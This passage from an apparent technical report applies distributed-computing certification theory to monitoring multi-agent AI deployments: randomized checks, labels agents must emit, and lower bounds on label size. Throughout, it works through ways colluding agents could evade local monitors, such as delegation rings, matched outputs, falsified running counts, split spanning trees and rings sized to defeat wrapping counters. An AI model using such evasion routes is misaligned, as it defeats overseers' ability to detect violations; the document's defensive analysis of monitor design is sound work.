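So the check is right at least 61.8% of the time in any deployment, and no monitor has to look beyond its own episode. As a practical monitor, though, it would be terrible, since it raises a false alarm 38.2% of the time when one episode legitimately uses the key. Raising *p* reduces the false alarms but also the detections:

| Chance that a user accepts (*p*) | False alarms with one user | Detection with two users | Detection with ten users |
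| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.618 | 38.2% | 61.8% | 99.2% |
| 0.9 | 10% | 19% | 65.1% |
| 0.99 | 1% | 2.0% | 9.6% |

### The limit on randomized checks

No cleverer local check can do better in the worst case. Fraigniaud and colleagues call a randomized check a (*p*, *q*)-decider if it accepts every good whole with probability at least *p* and rejects every bad one with probability at least *q*. They proved that if a hereditary property has a (*p*, *q*)-decider with

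*p*² + *q* > 1,

then it also has a deterministic local check, whose radius is larger by at most a constant factor. The at-most-one rule is hereditary and has no deterministic local check, so every local check for it obeys *p*² + *q* ≤ 1. A check that was right more than 61.8% of the time on both good and bad wholes would break this limit.

The square arises because the two users are too far apart to affect each other's monitors. Suppose a check accepts every compliant deployment with probability at least 0.9, and we arrange the episodes in a long line with U near one end and V near the other. We divide the stretch between them into 11 segments, spaced so that each is independent of the others. If every segment had more than a 1% chance of raising an alarm, the probability of no alarm in any of them would be below 0.99¹¹ ≈ 0.895, less than the required 0.9. So at least one segment raises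 an alarm with probability at most 1%.

That quiet segment separates the line into two sides. U's side looks the same as it does when only U used the key, so all its monitors accept with probability at least 0.9. The same is true of V's side. The sides are independent, so both accept with probability at least 0.81. Even counting the quiet segment, the check detects the violation at most 20% of the time. Lengthening the line shrinks the quiet segment's contribution and brings this limit arbitrarily close to 1 − *p*² = 19%.

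Raising the permitted number of users makes violations harder to detect reliably. *Randomized Distributed Decision* (Fraigniaud, Korman and colleagues, 2012) studies the rule that at most *k* nodes are selected. If each selected node accepts with probability *p*^(1/*k*), the check accepts with probability at least *p* when the rule holds and rejects with probability at least 1 − *p*^(1+1/*k*) when it is broken. The paper proves that no local check can exceed this trade-off. For *k* = 10, the best worst-case guarantee is about 52%, barely better than a coin toss. Intuitively, an eleventh user changes little when ten are allowed.

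Randomness doesn't help in deciding whether a graph is a tree, a connected graph without rings. According to the same paper, no local check for this property achieves *p* + *q* > 1, which is no better than ignoring the graph and accepting with a fixed probability. Randomizing the monitors' checks is therefore not a promising way to detect the delegation ring.

The paper also conjectured that the *p*² + *q* threshold holds for all properties, not just hereditary ones. Fraigniaud, Göös and colleagues refuted this in the journal version, using a gap between compliance and the smallest possible violation. For example, the rule might be that exactly one node is selected, in a network where a local count has already ruled out every number of selected nodes except 1, 11, 21 and so on. If each selected node accepts with probability 0.8, the check accepts compliant networks 80% of the time and catches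 at least 91% of violations, although no deterministic check with a small radius exists. The example is artificial, but it suggests that randomized checks are more useful when any violation must be large.

### Why repetition doesn't boost the odds

Here, a randomized program that is right 61.8% of the time can't be made reliable by running it many times and taking the majority answer, as it normally could, because, as Feuilloley notes, the nodes don't know the outcome of each run. Feuilloley and Fraigniaud add that when the whole is bad, a different node may reject in each run, so no node necessarily sees many rejections.

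In the key example, suppose the check is repeated 100 times with *p* = 0.618. If one episode used the key, its monitor rejects in about 38 runs. If two episodes did, each of their monitors also rejects in about 38 runs, so neither monitor's own tally shows whether another episode used the key. The number of runs with at least one rejection does differ, from about 38 if one episode used the key to about 62 if two did, but seeing this requires collecting every monitor's verdict on each run. Anyone who can do that could instead ask each monitor whether its episode used the key and count the answers, without randomness.

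Requiring a majority of monitors to reject, instead of just one, isn't a solution either. Feuilloley and Fraigniaud point out that for most standard problems this would require long-distance communication, because most nodes are too far from the fault to detect it.

### How much one view can reveal

If a property fails the indistinguishability test, no check can catch every violation without false alarms, but the views may still contain evidence of violations. In the delegation example, suppose that valid chains are usually short, and only one view in 1,000 from compliant deployments shows seven agents and no human. A monitor that raises an alarm at every such view couldn't certify anything, but it would catch every ring of eight or more agents with a false-alarm rate of 0.1%.

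Total variation distance measures how good such a detector can be. Let *P*₀(*v*) and *P*₁(*v*) be the probabilities of a view *v* under good and bad behavior, and let *a*(*v*) be the probability that the monitor raises an alarm when it reads *v*. Then

detection rate = Σ *a*(*v*) *P*₁(*v*) and false-alarm rate = Σ *a*(*v*) *P*₀(*v*),

where each sum runs over all possible views. Subtracting gives

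detection rate − false-alarm rate = Σ *a*(*v*) [*P*₁(*v*) − *P*₀(*v*)].

Since *a*(*v*) lies between 0 and 1, the sum is largest when the monitor always raises an alarm at views that are more likely under bad behavior and never at any others. What remains is the sum of the positive differences, which is exactly the total variation distance. Therefore

detection rate − false-alarm rate ≤ *d*(*P*₀, *P*₁).

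Hu and Wang (2026) state this bound in *When Local Monitors Miss Compositional Harm* for monitors that read one fragment of AI agents' work at a time. It is equivalent to Xu's limit on balanced accuracy but easier to use when a developer has fixed the false-alarm rate in advance.

For example, if the distance is 0.02 and the monitor may raise false alarms on 1% of good views, it can detect at most 3% of bad ones. Suppose 10 views out of 10,000 are bad. The monitor would raise about 100 false alarms and, on average, at most 0.3 true ones. A better model or prompt can bring a weak monitor up to this limit but not beyond it. To detect more bad views, the monitor has to read more information, or the developer has to accept more false alarms.

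The bound is only as reliable as the estimate of the distance, which nobody can calculate directly for free text. If a detector works, the distance is at least its detection rate minus its false-alarm rate on the data used to test it. If existing detectors fail, the distance may still be large, because a better detector may find a difference they missed.

### Two fair bits

Two views together can contain evidence that neither contains alone. Suppose agents A and C each output one bit. If they are honest, each bit is an independent fair coin flip. If they are colluding, both output the result of the same flip.

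| Outputs of A and C | Probability if honest | Probability if colluding |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0, 0 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| 0, 1 | 1/4 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 1/4 | 0 |
| 1, 1 | 1/4 | 1/2 |

A monitor that reads only A's output sees a fair coin flip whether or not the agents collude. The distance between the two cases is 0, so any alarm rule it uses has a detection rate equal to its false-alarm rate. Reading more of A's outputs doesn't help, because they are a series of fair coin flips in both cases. For a monitor that reads the pair, the distance is (1/2 − 1/4) + (1/2 − 1/4) = 1/2. If it raises an alarm whenever the bits match, it catches all collusion but also flags half of the honest pairs.

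The distance grows quickly with more pairs. Honest agents match on all of *m* independent pairs with probability 2^(−*m*), while colluding agents always do, so

*d* = 1 − 2^(−*m*).

With ten pairs, a monitor that raises an alarm only if all ten match still catches all collusion, and it flags honest agents once in 1,024 times. The monitor must know which of A's outputs belongs with which of C's. Real agents would be harder to judge, because colluding agents may match only some of the time and honest ones often match for innocent reasons.

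The one-alarm rule can extract a little of this evidence even from monitors that read one agent each. Suppose A's monitor raises an alarm when A outputs 1, and C's monitor raises one when C outputs 0. Both stay silent only when A outputs 0 and C outputs 1, which happens a quarter of the time with honest agents and never with colluding ones. The combined verdict therefore detects all collusion, but with a false-alarm rate of 75%. The gap between the detection rate and the false-alarm rate is 1/4, the most that any pair of such monitors can achieve under this rule. So a zero distance for every single view shows that each monitor's verdict is uninformative on its own, but it doesn't prove that the combined verdict is uninformative too.

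### False alarms add up

The one-alarm rule has the opposite problem in large deployments, where it rejects almost everything. If each of *n* independent good views draws a false alarm with probability *α*, then

P(at least one false alarm) = 1 − (1 − *α*)ⁿ.

With a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per view and 10,000 views, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 99.995%, and the expected number is 10. To keep that chance below 5%, the rate per view would have to be about one in 200,000. If the distance between good and bad views is 0.02, a monitor that strict can detect at most slightly more than 2% of bad views.

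This figure depends heavily on the false alarms being independent. If they all occurred together, the chance of at least one could be as low as 0.1%. Without any assumption about independence, the chance could be anywhere from *α* to *nα* (or 1, if that is smaller). A developer could measure how alarms cluster on past traffic before relying on either figure.

Counting flags can work much better than reacting to any single one if the violation affects many views. Suppose a monitor flags 1% of good views and 3% of bad ones, again independently. Across 10,000 views, a compliant deployment produces about 100 flags, give or take 10, while a deployment in which every view is slightly off produces about 300. A threshold of 200 flags would separate the two almost perfectly, even though the result for any single view is weak evidence. But if only one of the 10,000 views is bad, the expected number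 of flags rises from 100 to 100.02, a change too small for any threshold on the count to detect.

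## Designing the labels agents must emit

A label gives a monitor one fact about parts of the deployment that the monitor can't read. The scheme is sound only if no set of false labels can hide a violation from every monitor. In *Locally Checkable Proofs*, Göös and Suomela (2011) contrast such labels with advice, which nodes assume to be correct.

As before, the uses with AI agents are extrapolations unless a source about agents is cited beside them. Each monitor reads its own episode's log and label plus its neighbors' labels, so it never has to read another episode's transcript. The constructions again assume that the log and the edges are correct. Where a size depends on the number of episodes, the examples assume 10,000 episodes, so an identifier takes 14 bits.

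### Steps from a human

Monitors without labels can't check the rule "Every delegated task traces back to a human", because a ring of agents looks to each monitor like the middle of a valid chain. The distance label that Feuilloley uses for paths solves this. Each agent writes how many handoffs separate it from a human, and its monitor applies one of three checks.

- If the log shows that a person gave the agent its task, the label must be 1.
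- If the log shows that another agent delegated the task, the label must be one higher than that agent's label.
- If the log shows neither, the monitor raises an alarm.

In a valid chain, the true numbers pass everywhere. To see why no ring passes, suppose that *k* agents form a ring with labels *d*₁, …, *d*ₖ, and that every monitor accepts. Then

*d*₂ = *d*₁ + 1, *d*₃ = *d*₂ + 1, …, *d*ₖ = *d*ₖ₋₁ + 1, *d*₁ = *d*ₖ + 1.

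Adding these equations gives the sum of all the labels on the left and the same sum plus *k* on the right. This would require *k* to be 0, which is impossible, so at least one monitor must raise an alarm. For example, ten agents in a ring might write the numbers 1 to 10 in order. Nine pass, but the agent with label 1 received its task from the agent with label 10, so its label should be 11. If it writes 11, the next agent's label is wrong instead.

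Ten bits are enough for chains of up to 1,000 steps. The check must not let the counter wrap around from 1,023 to 0, because a ring of exactly 1,024 agents could then pass. For the same reason, agents can't save space by emitting only the remainder after dividing each distance by 3. Nine agents delegating in a ring, with the repeating labels 0, 1, 2, would all pass. Feuilloley, Sedláček and Slávik (2025) note in *Proving there is a leader without naming it* that these remainders are enough to show every node in a tree the direction of the root, but that works because a tree contains no rings.

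Some agent software already limits delegation depth, which requires a count of this kind. OpenClaw, a program for running AI agents, lets sub-agents delegate to a depth of 5 by default and lets users set a lower limit, according to its documentation page *Nested sub-agents and authentication*.

Draft internet standards for AI agents go further. The IETF's *OAuth Delegation Chain* (2026), a work in progress, builds on access tokens that can name every agent in a chain, from A to B to C. At 14 bits per name, a list of 1,000 steps would take 14,000 bits, compared with 10 for a step count, but investigators would know who passed the task on at each step. Asor's *Agent Delegation Chain* (2026) requires each agent's authority to be a subset of its delegator's, in a form that can be checked at the tool call without contacting a central server. This rule alone wouldn't expose a ring, since ten agents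 with identical permissions all satisfy it. But it complements a step count, because a low count doesn't show that the human wanted this particular piece of work.

Distances also help with rules that require something to exist, such as "Some person approved this release." Each agent labels its episode with the number of steps to the nearest episode that contains the approval. A monitor accepts a 0 only if the approval is in that episode's log, and accepts a higher number only if some neighboring episode's number is one lower. If nobody approved the release, the episode with the smallest number fails, because either its number is 0 and its log contains no approval, or its number is positive and no neighbor has a lower one.

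### A copied identifier

The rule "At most one episode used the signing key" needs a different label, because two users of the key may be far apart. Feuilloley's solution is to give every node the identifier of the selected one. For the key, every episode carries the identifier of the one episode that used it, and its monitor makes two checks:

1. The label is the same as every neighbor's label.
2. If this episode's log shows a use of the key, the label is this episode's own identifier.

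If nobody used the key, any identifier will do, as long as all the labels match.

Suppose episodes U and V both used the key. If either carries an identifier other than its own, it fails the second check. If both carry their own, their labels differ, so the label must change somewhere on any path from U to V, and the monitors on both sides of the change raise an alarm. With 14 bits per label, local monitors can therefore enforce a rule that no randomized check without labels can enforce reliably.

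The argument needs a path between U and V. If two teams of agents never exchange anything, each team can carry its own identifier and use the key once. Göös and Suomela list connectedness as a property that no labels can certify, however large. Two separate groups can each carry the labels that would be correct if that group were the whole deployment, and no monitor detects a problem. The operator has to ensure by other means that the graph is connected, for example by adding an edge from each episode to the one that started just before it.

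A more practical difficulty is that the first episode's label has to contain the identifier of an episode that may run days later. The operator can attach the labels after everything has finished, which is good enough for an audit. Or the operator can choose the permitted episode in advance and give its identifier to every episode at the start, which also lets a monitor stop the wrong episode before it uses the key.

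A rule that exactly one episode acts as coordinator is stronger than a rule that at most one does, because it also has to exclude deployments with no coordinator, in which every episode copies the identifier of an agent that never took the role. Feuilloley and colleagues describe the standard remedy, which combines the copied identifier with each episode's distance from the coordinator. Each episode also names a neighbor one step closer to the coordinator, and the episode at distance 0 must actually be coordinating.

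### Running counts

Suppose that agents may make at most 100 transfers in total along a sequence of episodes. Let *x*ᵢ be the number of transfers in episode *i*, according to the log, and let *c*ᵢ be the label, which gives the total so far. With *c*₀ = 0, the monitor at episode *i* checks that

*c*ᵢ = *c*ᵢ₋₁ + *x*ᵢ and *c*ᵢ ≤ 100.

The label needs 7 bits, enough for any number up to 127, however many episodes the sequence has. A monitor that knows the previous label can also act during an episode. For example, if that label gives a count of 90, the monitor can block the episode's eleventh transfer.

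Suppose the agents make 110 transfers over six episodes, which breaks the rule. To hide this, the agent in episode 4 writes 55 instead of 65, and the later agents continue from its number.

| Episode | Transfers in the log | True total | Label | The monitor's sum | Verdict |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 0 + 20 = 20 | Accept |
| 2 | 15 | 35 | 35 | 20 + 15 = 35 | Accept |
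| 3 | 30 | 65 | 65 | 35 + 30 = 65 | Accept |
| 4 | 0 | 65 | 55 | 65 + 0 = 65, not 55 | Alarm |
| 5 | 25 | 90 | 80 | 55 + 25 = 80 | Accept |
| 6 | 20 | 110 | 100 | 80 + 20 = 100 | Accept |

Only the monitor at episode 4 raises an alarm, although that episode made no transfers and episode 6 breaks the limit. If all the labels had been true, the monitor at episode 6 would have raised the alarm instead, because the count would have reached 110.

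The agents can't avoid an alarm by putting the false number somewhere else. Let *e*ᵢ = *c*ᵢ − *c*ᵢ₋₁ − *x*ᵢ be the error at episode *i*. When we add up the errors, the intermediate labels cancel, which leaves

*e*₁ + … + *e*₆ = *c*₆ − 110.

To stay within the cap, *c*₆ must be at most 100. The errors then add up to −10 or less, so at least one of them isn't zero. Spreading the shortfall over five episodes, at two transfers each, would set off five alarms instead of one.

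An alarm doesn't prove that the total exceeded the cap. If episode 6 had made only 5 transfers, the true total would have been 95, which is within the cap, but the false label at episode 4 would still have set off an alarm. Completeness guarantees only that correct labels pass, so an honest labeling mistake can cause a false alarm.

Garncarek and colleagues' method can tolerate such slips, up to *i* wrong labels within 2*i* + 1 steps of any node, if each monitor reads labels that far away. For a single slip, that means three steps. They proved that a view of *i* steps isn't enough, however large the labels. They demonstrated the method for certifying that a graph contains a ring, that it contains none, and that two colors are enough to color it, but not for certifying counts. For counts, it seems simpler to have the software around the agent do the addition.

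### Subtotals on a certified tree

A running count works only if episodes run one after another. When agents work in parallel, none of them has the current total, and if two episodes continue from the same count, the record has two separate totals and no combined one. The operator could give each of three agents a fixed quota, such as 40, 30 and 30 transfers, so that the agents don't need to share labels. But the first agent would have to stop at 40 even if the others had made none.

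The general solution uses a *spanning tree*, a selection of edges that connects all the nodes without forming a ring. One node is the root, and every other node has a *parent*, its neighbor on the way to the root. Each episode *v* writes a subtotal *s*(*v*), which covers itself and everything below it:

*s*(*v*) = *x*(*v*) + the sum of *s*(*u*) over all episodes *u* whose parent is *v*.

The root's subtotal is the total for the whole deployment, and the root's monitor compares it with the cap. *Fast and Compact Self-Stabilizing Verification, Computation, and Fault Detection of an MST* (Korman, Kutten and Masuzawa, 2015) describes this scheme for counting nodes, with *x*(*v*) = 1 for every node. With agents, that version could limit how many episodes a task may start.

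The tree needs checking too. Otherwise, the agents could divide the deployment into two trees, each with its own root. If one tree contained 60 transfers and the other 70, both roots would accept, although the total is 130. So each label also contains the root's identifier, the parent's identifier and the distance to the root. The monitor checks that:

- the root identifier is the same as every neighbor's;
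- an episode at distance 0 has the root's identifier as its own;
- every other episode is one step farther from the root than its parent.

These checks rule out a second root, because it would need a different root identifier and some pair of neighbors would then disagree. They also rule out a ring of parents, because the distances would have to keep rising all the way around. With a cap, the subtotals alone would expose any ring that contains a transfer, but other uses of the tree need the distances. Each label takes 49 bits, with 14 for each of the three tree fields and 7 for the subtotal.

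*Local Certification of Vertex and Edge Connectivity* (2026) calls certified spanning trees "a widely used building block" and notes that a disconnected graph can have a certified tree in each piece. Separate trees don't help with a cap on the overall total, because no monitor adds up the roots' totals.

In the twelve-episode deployment described earlier, a spanning tree uses 11 of the 12 edges. Suppose we leave out the edge from B2 to C3 and make A0 the root. If every episode makes 8 transfers, A1's subtotal is 88 and A0's is 96, which is within the cap of 100. But A0 was agent A's first episode, and its label depends on episodes that hadn't happened when it ended. Making C3 the root doesn't solve this, because A3 has no later episode to pass its subtotal to. A final reporting episode that reads from A3, B3 and C3 would solve it, because every subtotal could then move forward in time. The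 monitors would still check the total only at the end, whereas a running count can stop the 101st transfer before it happens.

How the log stores the tree affects how many monitors raise an alarm. A scheme is *error-sensitive* if the number of alarms grows in proportion to the number of nodes whose data must change to correct the structure. According to *Error-Sensitive Proof-Labeling Schemes* (2017), spanning trees have no such scheme if each node stores only a pointer to its parent, but have one if each node lists all its tree neighbors.

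For example, in a line of 100 episodes, the first 50 might point toward the left end and the rest toward the right end. Turning this into one tree would require changing 50 pointers, but with suitable labels only the two monitors in the middle raise an alarm. If the episodes list their tree neighbors instead, the only defect is a missing link between the two halves, and fixing it changes just two lists. In pipelines that discard most flags, as Anthropic's does, a single alarm about a large fault could easily get lost. This is a reason to log each delegation at both ends.

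### Writing down a run

Some rules depend on order, such as "After a failed test, release nothing until a test passes." A simple program can check this rule on one long log. It starts in the state "clear", switches to "blocked" after a failed test, and switches back after a passed test. It rejects any release made while in the "blocked" state.

When the log spans many episodes, each episode's label can record the program's state at the end of that episode. The next monitor starts the program in that state, runs it over its own episode's log, and checks that the program rejects nothing and ends in the state recorded on that episode's label. The first monitor always starts the program in the "clear" state.

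If every monitor accepts, the first label is correct because its monitor started from a known state. The second is then correct too, and so on along the sequence. So the labels describe a real run of the program, and no release happened while the state was "blocked". Each label takes one bit. The running count has the same form, with 101 states instead of two.

Bousquet, Feuilloley and Pierron (2022) use this construction for a broad class of rules in *What can be certified compactly?*. If a rule about a sequence can be written in *monadic second-order logic*, which allows statements about individual nodes and sets of nodes, then a finite automaton (a program with a fixed number of states) can check it. The label size therefore depends on the rule but not on the length of the sequence. They proved that this also holds for trees. The rule "There are never more releases than approvals" isn't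 in this class, because the program would have to track a difference that can grow without limit.

Interaction graphs are rarely trees, but many may resemble them. *Treewidth* measures how close a graph is to a tree, which has treewidth 1. *A Tight Meta-theorem for LOCAL Certification of MSO₂ Properties* (2025) shows that if the treewidth stays below a fixed limit, labels of size proportional to log *n* can certify any rule in a slightly richer version of the same logic. Shared files can push the treewidth above that limit. If 100 agents all read the same 100 files, and the files count as nodes, the treewidth is 100. The constant factor in the label size depends on the treewidth and the rule, and can be far too large to be practical.

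The same idea works for computations that many agents carry out together. Suppose agents hold an auction for a task by passing the lowest bid along until all of them know it. Each agent's label lists the messages it sent and received. Each agent's monitor checks that the agent computed its messages correctly and that every message it lists as received appears in the sender's label. If every monitor accepts, the labels describe a correct run of the auction, and the monitors can check whether the winner got the task.

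Feuilloley warns that this usually makes the labels larger than necessary, because most messages are redundant. Labels can be smaller if they record only the main steps. For example, the standard algorithms for finding a minimum-weight network that connects all nodes start with each node as its own group and repeatedly merge groups. The number of groups at least halves in each round, so 10,000 nodes need at most 14 rounds, and a label needs only a few entries per round.

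Sometimes a short proof of the result can replace the record of how anyone reached it. Suppose that each agent can take one task, each task needs one agent, and an operator wants to verify that the scheduler filled as many tasks as possible. By a classical theorem that Feuilloley cites, one bit per agent and per task is enough. The scheduler marks some agents and tasks so that:

- every suitable pair of agent and task has at least one marked member;
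- every pair in the actual assignment has exactly one;
- every marked agent or task is in the assignment.

Each pair in any other assignment would also have to include a marked agent or task, and no agent or task can appear in two pairs. So no other assignment can have more pairs than there are marks, and the number of marks equals the number of pairs in the actual assignment. Monitors can check all three conditions locally.

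*Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (2026) includes a certificate for an AI agent's individual actions that is similar to a recorded run. Each step has a condition that must hold before it and another that must hold after it, and the certificate links these conditions along the agent's whole trajectory. A proof checker has verified the underlying argument without extra assumptions. The approach works only if someone can state the conditions formally, which is much easier for "the account balance is at least 50" than for "the plan is harmless".

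### The whole map in every label

For a property that none of these labels fits, there is a universal solution. Every label contains a complete map of the deployment, with each episode's identifier, its data and its edges. The monitor makes three checks:

1. The map is the same as every neighbor's map.
2. The part of the map around this episode matches its log and its edges.
3. The property holds on the map.

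If the graph is connected and all monitors pass the first check, they all have the same map. If each episode also matches its own part of that map, the whole map is correct, and the third check tests the property on the actual deployment. When the property fails, every monitor rejects if the map is correct, and at least one rejects if it is not.

The map records whether each pair of nodes shares an edge, which takes *n*² bits. For 10,000 episodes, each label therefore holds 10⁸ bits, or 12.5 MB, and all the labels together take 125 GB. If the deployment has only 20,000 edges, listing them as pairs of identifiers takes 560,000 bits, or 70 kB, per label. Göös and Suomela point out that for trees the map's size grows only in proportion to *n*.

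These figures cover only the edges. If a property depends on what the agents wrote, the map must include that text too. If transcripts average 1 MB, each label grows to about 10 GB, and anyone who can read one label can read the whole deployment's history. An operator would then do better to keep one copy for a central monitor to read. The theory also leaves out the time the third check takes, which may be very long for a complicated property.

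Even a full map can't certify the calendar rule from earlier, because it contains only runs that happened.

### The constructions compared

| Property | Label | Size | Local check |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Every task traces back to a human | Steps from the human | 10 bits for up to 1,000 steps | One more than the delegator's label, or 1 if a person gave the task |
| Some episode contains an approval | Steps to the nearest approval | 14 bits | Some neighbor's label is one lower, or the label is 0 and the approval is in the log |
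| At most one episode used the key | Identifier of that episode | 14 bits | Same as all neighbors' labels; an episode that used the key carries its own identifier |
| At most 100 transfers in one sequence | Running count | 7 bits | Previous label plus own transfers, and no more than 100 |
| At most 100 transfers in a connected graph | Root, parent, distance and subtotal | 49 bits | The tree fields agree; the subtotal is own transfers plus the children's subtotals; the root's is at most 100 |
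| No release between a failed test and the next pass | State at the end of the episode | 1 bit | Running the rule from the previous state gives this state, with no rejection |
| The scheduler filled as many tasks as possible | A mark on some agents and tasks | 1 bit | Every suitable pair has a mark; every assigned pair has exactly one; everything marked is assigned |
| Any property of a connected graph | Full map | 10⁸ bits for the edges alone | Same map as all neighbors; correct around this episode; the property holds on it |

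## How large the labels must be

A developer may promise smaller labels than these constructions use. A *lower bound* is a proof that no scheme for a property can work with labels below a certain size, so anyone judging a monitoring proposal can reject a design with smaller labels without finding its flaw. As before, applying these proofs to agents is an extrapolation. Logarithms are to base 2, and "of order log *n*" means within a constant factor of log *n*.

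### Counters that wrap around

Suppose a vendor uses 4-bit step counts, which return to 0 after 15, to certify that every delegated task traces back to a human. Sixteen agents in a ring can label themselves 0 to 15 and pass every check, even though their task does not trace back to a human. In general, a wrapping counter of *k* bits fails on a ring of 2^*k* agents. Ostrovsky, Perry and Rosenbaum (2016), in *Space-Time Tradeoffs for Distributed Verification*, prove that labels that count modulo *s* can pass on a ring only if *s* divides its length. A ring of 17 agents would therefore still set off an alarm, but agents that can choose the length of their ring could avoid this by choosing a length of 16 or 32.

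The obvious repairs don't help much. If the counter stays at 15 after reaching it, a ring of any length passes if all its labels are 15. If the counter can't continue past 15, monitors reject valid chains that are longer. With a second counter that wraps after 15 steps, a ring passes only if its length is a multiple of 240, but the two counters together take 8 bits. A single 8-bit counter does slightly better, because a ring passes only if its length is a multiple of 256.

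### The crossing argument

No other use of the 4 bits would work either. Suppose each monitor in a valid chain of *n* agents reads its own agent's label and the delegator's label. With *k* bits there are 2^*k* possible labels, so if *n* is larger than 2^*k*, two agents *i* and *j*, with *j* later in the chain, must have the same label.

Now make agent *j* the delegator of agent *i* + 1, and discard everything outside that stretch. Agents *i* + 1 to *j* form a ring. Only agent *i* + 1 has a new delegator, whose label is the same as the old one's, so every monitor reads exactly what it read in the valid chain and accepts. (If *i* and *j* are neighbors, the monitor at *j* accepts a label equal to its delegator's, so a ring of any length can use that label throughout.) A sound scheme therefore needs

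*k* ≥ log₂ *n*.

For a chain of 1,000 agents, 9 bits give only 512 labels, so the 10-bit step count is the best possible for these monitors.

Feuilloley presents this *crossing* technique for monitors that read the labels on both sides. The argument then depends on finding two links with the same pair of labels at their ends, so the bound is about half as large. For a chain of 1,000 agents, this bound rules out 4-bit labels but not 5-bit ones.

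Crossing fails if monitors can also read the delegator's name, as they could in most real logs, because agent *i* + 1 now has a delegator with a different name. Göös and Suomela (2016), in *Locally Checkable Proofs in Distributed Computing*, get around this by combining many valid deployments instead of rearranging one. For the rule that exactly one episode acts as coordinator, their argument goes as follows:

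1. Prepare *n* first halves and *n* second halves of a ring, all with different names, and put a coordinator in each first half. Joining every first half to every second half gives *n*² valid rings.
2. Record the labels near one of the two joins in each ring. If labels are much shorter than log *n*, there are fewer than *n*^(1/3) possible patterns, so more than *n*^(5/3) rings share the same one.
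3. By a theorem in graph theory, these rings must include all four combinations of some two first halves, *a* and *a*′, with some two second halves, *b* and *b*′.
4. Cut open the rings *ab* and *a*′*b*′ at that join and connect them into one ring of twice the length. Every view in it occurs in one of the four valid rings, so every monitor accepts, although there are now two coordinators.

Spanning trees need labels of order log *n* by the same argument, so the copied identifiers and tree labels described earlier are within a constant factor of the smallest possible. *Local Certification of Vertex and Edge Connectivity* proves a related bound for certifying that a graph stays connected after losing any *k* − 1 nodes, or any *k* − 1 edges. For *k* of at least 3, this needs order (log *n*)/*k* bits even when monitors see their neighbors' identifiers.

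Not every global property has such a bound. Göös and Suomela give the example of a ring, where one-bit labels are enough to prove that the number of nodes is even, since they can alternate between 0 and 1, but proving that it is odd takes order log *n* bits. For general graphs, *The local complexity of certifying parity* (Feuilloley and Valenzuela, 2026) reports that no non-trivial lower bound is known for proving that the number is even. The best known method basically certifies the exact number of nodes.

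### Histories that form a line

One-bit labels were enough for the rule "After a failed test, release nothing until a test passes", however long the history. For histories that form a line, fixed-size labels can certify exactly the rules that a finite automaton can check. The earlier construction, which records the automaton's state after each episode, proves half of this result, namely that fixed-size labels can certify every rule a finite automaton can check.

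For the other half, Bousquet, Feuilloley and Zeitoun (2025), in *Complexity landscape for local certification*, turn any scheme with *k*-bit labels into an automaton. Each state is a pair of labels on neighboring nodes. The automaton can move from (*c*₁, *c*₂) to (*c*₂, *c*₃) if a monitor accepts the label *c*₂ between neighbors with labels *c*₁ and *c*₃. Two extra states handle the ends of the line. The automaton's successful runs correspond exactly to the labelings that every monitor accepts. It has 2^(2*k*) + 2 states, a fixed number if *k* is fixed.

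A rule that no finite automaton can check, such as "There are never more releases than approvals", therefore needs labels that grow with the history. Suppose a history has 10,000 episodes, with *m* approvals in the first half and *m* releases in the second, at most one per episode. There are 5,001 possible values of *m*, and all these histories comply. With 6-bit labels, the two episodes on either side of the midpoint can have only 4,096 different pairs of labels, so two values of *m*, say 20 and 30, must share a pair. If we join the first half of the history with 20 approvals to the second half of the one with 30 releases, the result breaks the rule, but every monitor still accepts it. The labels therefore need at least 7 bits. Recording the difference between approvals and releases takes 13.

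### Gaps between possible sizes

In this setting, the label size a property needs can't grow arbitrarily slowly. Bousquet and colleagues proved that if labels smaller than (log log *n*)/*c* can certify a property of paths, for some *c* above 1 and all large *n*, then labels of constant size can too. On rings the threshold is higher, at (log *n*)/*c* for any *c* above 12.

The proof for paths works by counting the states of automata. For a property that constant-size labels can't certify, an automaton with at most about 2^(2^(2*k*+1)) states can recognize the path lengths for which *k*-bit labels work but shorter ones don't. The shortest path the automaton accepts can't be longer than its number of states. So if any lengths need *k* bits, at least one such length *n* is within that limit, and for that *n*, *k* is at least of order log log *n*.

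Some properties need labels of exactly this size. Their example is that the number of nodes is not 2, 6, 30, 210 or any other product of the first few primes. Any two different lengths up to *n* leave different remainders when divided by some number no larger than about log *n*, and a counter modulo that number takes only order log log *n* bits. The intermediate size disappears on rings, roughly because a ring has no ends where a counter could start at 0 and finish at some other remainder, so a counter can prove only that a number divides the length.

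In practice the gap matters little for the number of bits, since log log *n* is about 3.7 for 10,000 episodes and 4.3 for a million. It is more useful for judging claims about how label size grows. If a designer says that a scheme for checking a rule about a line of episodes needs labels that grow, but more slowly than log log *n*, either a fixed size would do or the scheme doesn't work.

The result also assumes that nodes are anonymous and aren't given *n*, that the graph is a path or ring, and that monitors read only their neighbors' labels. Real logs often violate these assumptions. For paths, Bousquet and colleagues extend the gap to any fixed radius and to nodes that carry data from a finite set. The gap also holds, at least on paths without data, if each node is given its own unique name and names can be arbitrarily large, as with long random strings.

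The gap disappears for paths whose nodes hold data if the nodes are named 1 to *n* or know *n* exactly. To show this, Bousquet and colleagues take any function *f* that grows without limit, however slowly. The first and last *f*(*n*) nodes each hold one bit, and the rule is that the two strings match. Monitors that know *n* can work out how long the strings should be. Labels of order *f*(*n*) bits are enough to carry the string from one end to the other, and no scheme can check the rule with labels of a smaller order. Some rules therefore need labels of order log log log *n* bits.

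This applies to logs that number episodes in order, because the numbers contain no information about the strings. If monitors can trust the numbers, the match with finite automata also no longer holds. For example, the last monitor can check "The number of episodes is a perfect square" without any labels, although no finite automaton can. A trusted episode number is in effect a 14-bit label that the operator has already supplied. It doesn't lower the 7-bit bound for approvals and releases, because both halves of the joined history keep their original numbers.

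### When labels must hold nearly the whole record

In the approvals example, information could pass between the two halves of the history only through the labels at the midpoint. *Communication complexity* studies how many bits two parties must exchange to answer a question about their combined data, and its methods give much larger lower bounds on label size.

Suppose a single link connects two teams of agents, and there are 1,000 dangerous tools, each made of two parts. Team A holds the first part of some tools, and team B holds the second part of some. To prove that the teams together hold both parts of some tool, the labels can name that tool, which takes 10 bits, and lead to the episodes that contain its parts.

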